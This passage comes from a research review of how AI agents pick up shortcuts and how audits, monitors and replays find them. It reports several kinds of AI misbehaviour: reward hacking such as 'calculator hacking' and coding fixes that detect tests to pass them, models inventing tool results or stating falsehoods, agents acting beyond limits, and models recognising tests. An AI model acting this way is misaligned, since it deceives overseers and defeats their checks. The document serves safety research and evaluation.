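But the code cues might also have been weaker. To separate the two explanations, the researchers swapped the cues. Search-related cues on the mathematics questions produced no meaningful rise in Python calls. Code-related cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. (The rise is 5.7 points compared with the agent trained without the cue, which searched slightly less when the cue was present.) So a strong shortcut seems to need both a tool the agent has learned to use and a cue whose meaning fits that tool.

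The evidence about competence is thin, however. It comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with one short training run per condition and only two kinds of task. Any other difference between factual questions and mathematics could also explain the result. If competence is the explanation, an ablation that finds nothing early in training may have to be repeated once the agent gets better at using its tools.

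### How reliable a cue has to be

A cue in a real training environment would seldom match one type of task perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore varied how many of the training questions with answer tags were factual:

| Share of cued questions that were factual | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
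| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut seems to appear between 70% and 80%. The researchers tested only this cue and leave open whether the threshold would be the same for other cues or with longer training.

In CoinRun, by contrast, exceptions in only 2% of levels helped a great deal. This is probably because an agent that ran past a misplaced coin lost the whole reward for that level, whereas an agent that searched the web unnecessarily lost no reward if it then answered correctly. If so, shortcuts that waste effort without spoiling the result should persist through more exceptions than shortcuts that make the agent fail.

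### Paying for needless tool calls

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by making needless calls expensive. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether the question could be answered without each tool call. If $n$ is the number of calls it judged unnecessary, the new reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,n,$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the old reward of 1 or 0. A correct answer with one needless search now earns 0.5, and with two it earns nothing. With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics questions, with or without the cue. Its accuracy with the cue present was higher than under the old reward for all three cues.

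Nobody has to name the cue, because the judge assesses the agent's behaviour. The penalty should therefore also discourage needless searches triggered by cues that nobody has noticed, but it doesn't address shortcuts that lead to other kinds of mistake. Another limitation is that the published results for this reward are for mathematics, where the right number of searches is almost always zero. An agent that had learned to search too rarely would do just as well on these questions and would do worse only on factual ones.

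### Renaming the tools

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that were already part of the training environments. It changed only the names of the actions in 16 environments from two widely used collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. The tasks include shopping on a simulated website, household chores described in text, database queries and science experiments.

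Their method, PIPE, uses two sets of new names. One contains synonyms, so "click" becomes "press" or "select", and the other contains meaningless labels such as "z1" and "z2". The instructions list the new names with a full description of each action. When the agent uses a new name, a small program translates it back, and the environment runs exactly as before. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error message.

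The agents had learned by imitation. Their developers had recorded a stronger model solving tasks in these environments and trained the agents to reproduce the recordings, with no reward involved. These are the scores on the AgentBench shopping task:

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
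| AgentLM, small | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM, medium | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM, large | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

The last four models had trained on recordings from AgentBench. The medium AgentLM beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with the original names but trailed it by 52 with synonyms. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) repeated the test on the small AgentLM, whose score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" were renamed "find" and "press".

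The column for meaningless names is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 mini had no such training and still fell almost as far as the AgentLM models. A good name tells the agent something useful, so removing it can make the task harder even when a description remains. Synonyms are a fairer test, and with them the general-purpose models lost at most 4 points on this task.

This table also compares different models, so some of the contrast could come from differences other than the training. Gu and colleagues dealt with this on AgentGym by testing the same models before and after they trained them on recordings. Each cell below gives the scores with original names, synonyms and meaningless names, in that order:

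| Model and task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, shopping | 10.8 / 13.3 / 14.6 | 86.4 / 80.4 / 84.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, shopping | 28.3 / 11.6 / 16.1 | 85.8 / 50.6 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 60.1 / 55.3 / 50.8 | 86.2 / 67.1 / 59.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, household | 7.5 / 7.0 / 5.0 | 30.5 / 10.5 / 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, household | 46.0 / 47.0 / 52.0 | 51.0 / 36.5 / 37.5 |

These results are much less uniform than the collapse on AgentBench. On the shopping task, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its gain from training. On the household tasks, Gemma3-4B lost most of its gain when synonyms replaced the original names, and all of it when meaningless names did. Qwen3-8B did worse on the renamed household tasks after training than before, but its score with the original names rose, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the decline.

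Gu and colleagues also examined how the agents failed. In one shopping task, the instructions allowed only "find" and "press", but the agent called "click". The environment returned a message that "click" was invalid and that the agent should use "press", but the agent called "click" again. When the new names were synonyms, Gemma3-4B called old names about 13 times per science task after training, compared with about once in seven tasks before training. This is good evidence that the names themselves caused much of the trouble, since a model confused only by an unfamiliar screen would have no reason to produce the old names.

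The damage tended to be greatest in environments with many actions. The science environment has 26 action names, while the database task in AgentGym has one, and renaming it made little difference. Gu and colleagues suggest that an agent learns what an action means when it has few actions and plenty of examples, but memorises names when it has many actions and little practice with each. This fits their results, but they didn't vary the number of actions in a controlled way.

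### Interface Reliance

A drop in score reflects both an agent's preference for old names and its ability to recover from error messages. To measure the preference separately, Gu and colleagues offered both names for every action, either of which worked, and counted which one the agent chose.

Let $u_k$ be the number of times the agent used original names in task $k$, and $v_k$ the number of times it used synonyms. Interface Reliance is the geometric mean of the ratios from all $K$ tasks:

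$$\text{IR} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{u_k+\alpha}{v_k+\alpha}\right)^{1/K}.$$

The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means no overall preference, and a ratio of 3 means the agent used the original names roughly three times as often as the synonyms. The researchers ran every task twice, listing the original names first in one run and the synonyms first in the other, so that any tendency to pick the first option would cancel out.

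Multiplying the ratios and taking the root, instead of averaging them, stops a few long tasks from dominating. Suppose an agent uses one synonym in one task and 20 original names in another. The two ratios are $1/2$ and $21$. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which suggests an overwhelming preference for the original names, while the formula gives $\sqrt{0.5 \times 21} \approx 3.2$.

On AgentBench's household tasks, Interface Reliance was 15.5 for the medium AgentLM and 9.9 for the large one, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. On the science tasks, it ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 for the trained models and was at most 1.1 for the untrained ones.

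On the AgentBench shopping task, however, it was 1.00 for the medium AgentLM and 0.93 for the large one, the agents whose scores had collapsed when the old names disappeared. Gu and colleagues read values near 1 as a weak preference, but that is hard to reconcile with the collapse. One possible reason is that the constant $\alpha$ also gives a value of exactly 1 to an agent that uses neither name. Another is that an agent may have no preference while the familiar names are on the screen but still depend on seeing them. Whatever the reason, a value near 1 doesn't show that an agent can do without the original names.

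Interface Reliance can also change during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on recordings for eight passes and tested it after each one. On the database task, the score with original names rose at first while the score with new names fell, so Interface Reliance went up. The score with new names later recovered. On the science tasks, the gap between the two scores never closed. An ablation result therefore applies to one version of an agent and may not hold for the next.

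### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Because Gu and colleagues studied models trained by imitation, their results don't show whether reinforcement learning creates the same dependence. Lv and colleagues found that random tool names harmed a model trained by reinforcement learning less than one trained by imitation.

Tajdini and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tool use. They put typos in the requests, added lookalike tools, or added a cheaper or faster version of the right tool under a new name, so that the familiar name was now the worse choice. The mean below is over these altered versions:

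| Model | Unaltered tests | Mean of altered tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 63.7% | 33.9% | 29.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after | 73.3% | 40.6% | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before | 84.2% | 73.9% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after | 84.8% | 76.4% | 8.4 |

Reinforcement learning widened the gap slightly for one model and narrowed it slightly for the other. Both models also became more accurate on the altered tests. So most of the weakness existed before this training and remained after it.

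Replacing the tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01" raised the trained Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 29.3% to 46.0% on questions that asked for the cheaper or faster tool. The familiar name had been leading the model to the wrong choice.

Hiding the names does not make a model use the descriptions, though. In one version of their training, Tajdini and colleagues hid the names and added a single near-duplicate tool to each list. The resulting model chose largely by position, getting 70.8% right when the correct tool came first and 16.5% when the more expensive one did. Developers who tested only for reliance on names would have missed this. Shuffling the tools and adding a worse copy of each one reduced the problem, as did penalizing the model for choosing differently when equivalent tools had different labels. But the best version of Qwen2.5-3B still lost 18.8 points on the altered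 tests.

### The features nobody changed

The experiments on planted cues and renamed tools give convincing evidence about the features they changed. Yang and colleagues put the cue into the training data themselves, so they knew what to test. Their results prove that reinforcement learning can create this kind of shortcut and provide some evidence about when it does. They can't show whether an agent trained on ordinary data has picked up such a cue, or which one.

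The action names that Gu and colleagues changed were an artifact of the environments rather than a planted cue, and the agents had learned to depend on them. But the researchers decided in advance to change the names, and they kept everything else the same in both versions of each task. The agents may also have learned from the recordings to rely on the order in which the instructions list the actions, the wording of the replies or the usual sequence of steps. Qwen3-8B lost only 2 to 6 points when the actions in the shopping task were renamed. This suggests that it depended little on the names there, but an agent that always followed the same sequence of pages would also have passed the test.

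Past failures can supply a better list of changes to test. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) collects 22 changes to requests, tools and tool results, each based on a public bug report or a published study. It tests 21 models, some of them trained by reinforcement learning. Typos and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading names and descriptions reduced it by about 40% and errors on the first tool call by about 30%. Someone who tested only for typos, probably the first change to come to mind, would have thought the models robust.

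Such a list depends less on one team's imagination, but it is biased towards crashes, hangs and wrong answers, because those are what people report as bugs. People have no reason to report an agent that searches the web needlessly and then answers correctly, as Yang and colleagues' agent often did.

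## Finding habits in agents that nobody suspected

To run a targeted ablation, an investigator chooses a cue to change and a behaviour to measure. For an image classifier, which can only give an answer, the behaviour is rarely in doubt. An agent does so much before answering that people may anticipate neither the cue nor the behaviour. Yang and colleagues knew to count needless web searches because they had planted a cue for searching. A developer who didn't know about the cue would first have had to notice the searches.

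### Calculator hacking and goblins

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as reward hacking, another name for a reward exploit. A test that compared final answers could easily have missed it, because the arithmetic may be right with either tool. The habit is visible in the tool calls, but a reviewer would need a reason to read them.

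Once people know about such a habit, they can test for it in every later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes this one among its checks for deception, as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

The same model also had a more harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained after the launch that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI measured these words only because the researcher had already noticed them. Comparing the frequency of every word before and after the launch would probably have revealed the increase without anyone suspecting it first.

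The cause took longer to find. When mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, a second analysis showed that they were concentrated in one optional personality, "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs that contained the words.

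The weakness of this comparison is that an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. Deleting only the goblin and scoring the output again would have shown whether the word itself raised the reward. There is better evidence that the habit spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The company had also reused model outputs as training examples, which could have reinforced the habit.

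GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Ablating the Nerdy prompt in GPT-5.5 would therefore not have explained the habit. A search of its training examples also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The habit came from a reward for conversational style, not from an environment for training agents, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. But it shows that a habit can spread well beyond the setting in which training rewarded it.

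### Replaying real conversations

Both habits appeared in ordinary use, so developers could look for the next one by trying a new model on ordinary requests before they release it. Williams and colleagues call their version of this deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
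2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next reply.
3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. **Estimate.** Add any new kinds to the list, write a fixed grading instruction for each kind, and count how often each occurs.
5. **Check.** After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

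The third step is an untargeted test. Because the new model writes the replies, it can find a habit that was absent from the original conversations. The fourth and fifth steps concern behaviours already named, but they make the method unusually easy to check, since the developer commits to a predicted number and later learns the actual one.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in that traffic. The automated audit found it when they retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it. Williams and colleagues call this result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

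The main test of the forecasts was GPT-5.4, with 20 kinds of behaviour. The researchers improved their method after the release and then fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. These are five of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
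| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The forecast for inventing tool results was excellent, but the one for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, the worst of all 20. A developer who relied on it would have thought the habit was dying out when it was about to triple. The behaviour already had a name and a grader, so neither a missing cue nor a missing behaviour explains the error.

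To find the source of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the users' messages then came from the right model's traffic, any remaining error had to come from the simulated set-up. The set-up turned out to cause most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected. A habit that involves a tool can evidently depend on set-up details that nobody thought important.

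The method was better at predicting large changes. The simulation can be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and harassment, over three releases. Rates changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

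A replay also covers only the kinds of use included in it. The sample left out conversations with attached files, business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, and the new model wrote only one reply in each conversation. The replay could miss habits that develop over many steps, or that appear only when people find new uses for a stronger model.

Researchers outside the company can't replay private conversations, but public ones are a partial substitute. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

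### Models can tell a test from real use

Real conversations have another advantage. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use:

| Source of the record | Share labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |
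| Coding tests | 99.5% to 100% |
| Mathematics and question-answering tests | 98.9% to 99.9% |
| Tests for scheming and reward hacking | Nearly 100% |

The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

Targeted ablations have this problem too. The two versions in a counterfactual pair usually look equally like a test. If an agent therefore behaves carefully in both, the measured difference is zero, even if the cue strongly affects its behavior in real use.

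However, a model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge. In the scheming tests, which look for deception and sabotage, GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a possible alignment test in 26.8% of cases. It never did so in the coding and mathematics tests, although the model could identify nearly all of them when asked. So the worry is serious for tests of misconduct, but the evidence for it is weaker when an ablation renames a tool in a coding task.

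### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. Its next step may depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls and on files that have since changed. Developers can't connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.5 with a second language model, GPT-5.4, simulating the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, Codex. To keep the simulated replies realistic, GPT-5.4 had access to the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code and return the real output.

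Another copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell a real record from a simulated one. Without the extra material, it chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases. With all of it, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance. That is a large improvement in realism, but the same model produced the tool results and judged them, so it may miss flaws typical of its own output. A more direct check is to simulate a model already in use and compare the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the two were similar.

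If this holds up elsewhere, it would make unknown habits in agents at work much easier to search for. It doesn't cover the training environments where agents pick up their habits, and those environments may look nothing like an employee's request.

### Auditing the training environments

Developers can also search an environment for flaws before training an agent in it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for coding tasks, in which an agent earns its reward by writing a fix that passes a set of tests.

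Rajan asked a language model to propose up to three fixes for each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. The fixes were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the fixes that passed and the correct solution on the same inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the results ever differed. Rajan counted 11 hackable tasks (22.4%) with Claude Sonnet 4. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the counts were 28, 29 and 28 in three separate runs, an average of 57.8%.

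These rates include fixes that differed from the correct one only on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention. Without those fixes, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. Other fixes were plainly fraudulent, including one that switched off the repair only when it detected that a particular test was running.

Running the correct solution as a comparison proved essential. When Rajan hid that solution from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the "exploits" that passed were the correct fix.

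A hackable task only gives an agent the opportunity to cheat. To see what training had actually rewarded, Rajan turned to the published records from which developers had trained an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each record because its fix passed the tests. Rajan set aside fixes that were identical to the correct one and ran 873 of the others:

| Result | Number | Share |
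|---|---|---|
| Differed from the correct fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differed on an input that the task describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong, in the judgment of a language model | 60 | 6.9% |

A second model reviewed the same 169 fixes without seeing the first model's verdicts. Both models called 56 wrong, and at least one called 92 wrong, so the share lies between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on whether both must agree or one verdict is enough. No person labelled any of the fixes. One fix checked for the exact value that the test used. Another detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table the agent had written.

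Nobody had to guess these tricks in advance, because any difference from the correct solution raised suspicion. But the audit can find only reward exploits, because an agent with a shortcut still writes a correct fix in training, and comparing that fix with the correct solution would not reveal the shortcut.

Rajan cites other audits with similarly mixed results. One found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks for agents were hackable. In another, 34.4% of 4,487 attempts that had passed five benchmarks failed additional tests written for the audit.

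### Watching the agent work

People discovered many earlier exploits by watching what an agent did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them new. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored 20% more than human players on average. StarCraft II agents rewarded for damaging enemies let the enemies' shields recover so that they could damage them again.

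The programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent left the first room quickly but then got stuck in one part of the starting town. Whidden studied the spot and found that the water and flowers there were animated, so the screen kept changing and the agent kept earning rewards. He solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

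A list of suspected cues probably would not have included the flowers. The failure was still easy to spot because the agent stood still in an exploration game, but few shortcuts are that obvious.

People watching an agent can miss even a crude exploit. In another of the accounts, people judged from video whether a robot hand was holding an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. The researchers added visual cues so that the judges could estimate depth. Finding one exploit also doesn't rule out others. Dharna and colleagues report that after the StarCraft researchers closed the shield loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

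The collection can't show how often watching works, since it contains only exploits that somebody noticed and found worth telling.

### Automated review of transcripts

Agents now produce far more records than people can read, so developers have language models read them first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that assigns each coding transcript a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. People mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4.

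In simulated use by employees, the monitor gave a severity of 3 to 0.01% of transcripts from both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, and never gave a 4. Most of what it flagged was minor. The researchers then grouped the flagged transcripts by the user's situation and the agent's action. GPT-5.5 more often than its predecessor treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on how it could change the code, and took action when the user had only asked a question. The groups were more informative than the overall rate because they described particular habits that developers could investigate.

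OpenAI tested how well such a monitor detects misbehaviour that isn't in its instructions. When the instructions described the relevant kinds of misbehaviour, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or above 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity 3. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the instructions, or nearly all the detail about it, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above.

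So the monitor usually detected that something was wrong but often rated it as too mild to pass on to a person. The company says it is developing further stages to pass on milder cases that look unusual. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much detection depends on someone having named the problem. The result may still be too optimistic, because people had already found and labeled all the cases. A habit that looks like competent work would presumably be detected less often.

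### Blind audits and reading internal activity

A stricter test is to plant a problem in a model and have people look for it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it expected would score well with the programs that grade answers in training, even when that meant exploiting the programs' mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's training data and internal parameters, while the fourth could only converse with it.

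Three out of four is a good result, but with so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The researchers had also planted the objective deliberately, which left explicit evidence in the training data for the teams to find. A habit learned from an accidental regularity would not leave such explicit evidence.

Language models can now conduct such investigations themselves, using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first copy, $V$, turns a list of internal numbers, called an activation $h$, into a short text. The second, $R$, estimates the activation from that text alone. Training makes $R(V(h))$ as close to $h$ as possible, so the text has to preserve information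 about what the model is processing.

Agents with this tool were better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data. The tool also revealed cases, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, in which that model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although nobody had tampered with the model and it never mentioned being tested.

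Text is more useful than an explanation map to someone who doesn't already suspect a cue, because text can name the cue, while a map leaves that to the person. But training only requires that the text let the second copy rebuild the numbers, not that it be true. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods, including changing the prompt.

Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning may be getting less informative. In the December post *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also says that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on translations of internal activity, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

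### What an empty search rules out

Most searches find nothing new, and the value of that result depends on how many cases the search covered. Suppose that a habit occurs in a share $p$ of cases and that the search recognises it whenever it occurs. The chance of finding nothing in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty search:

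$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If the habit doesn't appear in 300 cases, it probably occurs in fewer than 1% of such cases. With 300,000 cases, the limit falls to 0.001%.

Williams and colleagues used a more cautious version when they looked for new misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The simple rule would give a limit of 0.0004%. But they didn't assume that the audit would notice a single occurrence, only that it would notice any type that came up at least ten times. They also wanted 95% confidence for up to ten unknown types at once, which leaves a 0.5% chance of error for each:

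$$\Pr[\text{fewer than 10 occurrences in } 700{,}000] \leq \frac{0.05}{10}.$$

A type of misbehaviour has to occur about 20 times on average to meet this condition, and 20 in 700,000 is roughly 0.003%. The audit found no new types, so by this reasoning no unknown type was more common than that.

A rate of 0.003% is low for one user, but across a billion replies it would still allow about 30,000 cases of a habit that nobody knows about. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million, which is why OpenAI keeps using tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

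The limit depends heavily on the assumption that the search recognises every occurrence. If it recognises a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to about $3/(sn)$. When the relevant category was missing, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rated fewer than half of the serious cases high enough for a person to review. At that sensitivity, the limit is more than $6/n$. If a habit looks so ordinary that the search never recognises it, $s$ is zero, and finding nothing sets no limit on how often the habit occurs.

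Independence matters just as much for agents. Suppose a developer finds nothing in 10,000 attempts drawn from 50 environments. If a habit depends on some oddity of the environment, attempts in the same environment will all show it or all lack it, so the effective number of cases is 50. The upper limit on how common the habit could be is then about 6% of environments, not 0.03% of attempts. Reading another 10,000 attempts in the same 50 environments would hardly change that limit.

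The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing its alignment assessment and its experience with deliberately harmful training. It makes a weaker claim about misalignment that depends on context, which is that the expected harm is low, and it concedes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Shortcuts depend on context by definition, so a search that finds nothing is least reassuring for them.

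### Estimating how many problems remain

When two independent searches find problems, the overlap between their findings roughly indicates how many problems both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one audit team finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 problems are half of the total, there are about 20. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ problems found and $m$ in common,

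$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

Together the teams have found 16 different problems, so about 4 remain to be found. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 16 to 25.

That range accounts only for chance. The formula also assumes that the teams search independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training, tools and published examples tend to find the same things, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Suppose there are another 30 problems that neither team would think to look for. The teams would still find 12 and 10 problems, with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20 when the true total was 50. The method estimates only how many problems these teams could have found, and most unsuspected shortcuts may not be among them.

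In Rajan's audit, for example, three runs of Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Together they found 35 different tasks, 29 of them in at least two runs. If every hackable task were equally easy to find, this overlap would mean each run found about 80% of them. The three runs together would then miss less than 1%, so the list of 35 would be practically complete.

But the three runs used the same model and the same instructions, so all three would miss any hackable task which that model can't find. Sonnet 4 had found only 11 hackable tasks among the same 49. If someone had run it three times and got the same 11 each time, the formula would have given a total of 11.

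A new search can find problems even after a thorough repair. Engineers spent 404 hours revising SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version, and 23 of them still accepted a wrong fix.

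## How far the record carries over to agents

Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from classifiers. The table shows how well its main lessons seem to apply to agents.

| Lesson from classifiers | For agents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the same source miss shortcuts | Holds | Good scores collapsed when researchers renamed tools or developers switched scaffolds |
| A clean ablation clears only the cue it changed | Holds | This follows from the design of the test, whatever the system |
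| Removing one shortcut can strengthen another | Probably holds | A model trained with hidden tool names chose tools by position, but this is a single case |
| Redundant cues hide one another | Unclear | One study of coding agents found no sign of it |
| Accuracy can hide reliance on a cue | Stronger | A planted cue caused many needless web searches but hardly changed accuracy |
| A system's output seldom reveals the cue | Weaker | An agent's tool calls are on record, though someone still has to notice the habit |

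Agent benchmarks often come from the same source as the training tasks. In ALFWorld, for example, a widely used set of household tasks described in text, the test instructions follow the same sentence templates as the training instructions and differ only in the objects they name (*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, 2026). That paper supplies 6,554 paraphrased instructions so that researchers can change the wording without changing the task.

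### Rebuilding the environment

A program can rewrite a software repository as often as researchers like, whereas nobody can retake 100,000 chest X-rays with another hospital's equipment. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the repositories for the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed the repositories' own files, classes and functions, and reordered the code within files. They also replaced code near the bug with different code that does the same thing. When they changed the code itself, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

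| Model | Bugs fixed, original | Bugs fixed, rewritten | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 bugs) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Renaming had the largest effect, lowering the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own. Because the program replaced every name, the test was much broader than an ordinary ablation, and the researchers didn't have to guess which names mattered. It still left other features unchanged, such as the scaffold and the kind of task.

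The rewritten tasks might simply have been harder. To check, Chen and colleagues rewrote 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.3% of them both before and after the rewriting. This is weak evidence, because 17.3% is only 19 tasks, and a loss in the same proportion as before would have been four or five. A separate test also points to memory. Given only a task's identifier and fragments of the bug report, every model recalled unstated details of more than 65% of the tasks. The familiar names were therefore probably a cue that the models had learned from public code, not from a flaw in a reinforcement learning environment.

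Testing redundant cues one at a time can understate their combined effect. In the UrbanCars pictures, two misleading cues together did far more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Here, the four changes together lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 11.2 points, slightly less than the 12.0-point sum of their separate effects. The joint loss was also smaller than the sum for the other two models with separate figures, so testing these particular cues one at a time would not have hidden much.

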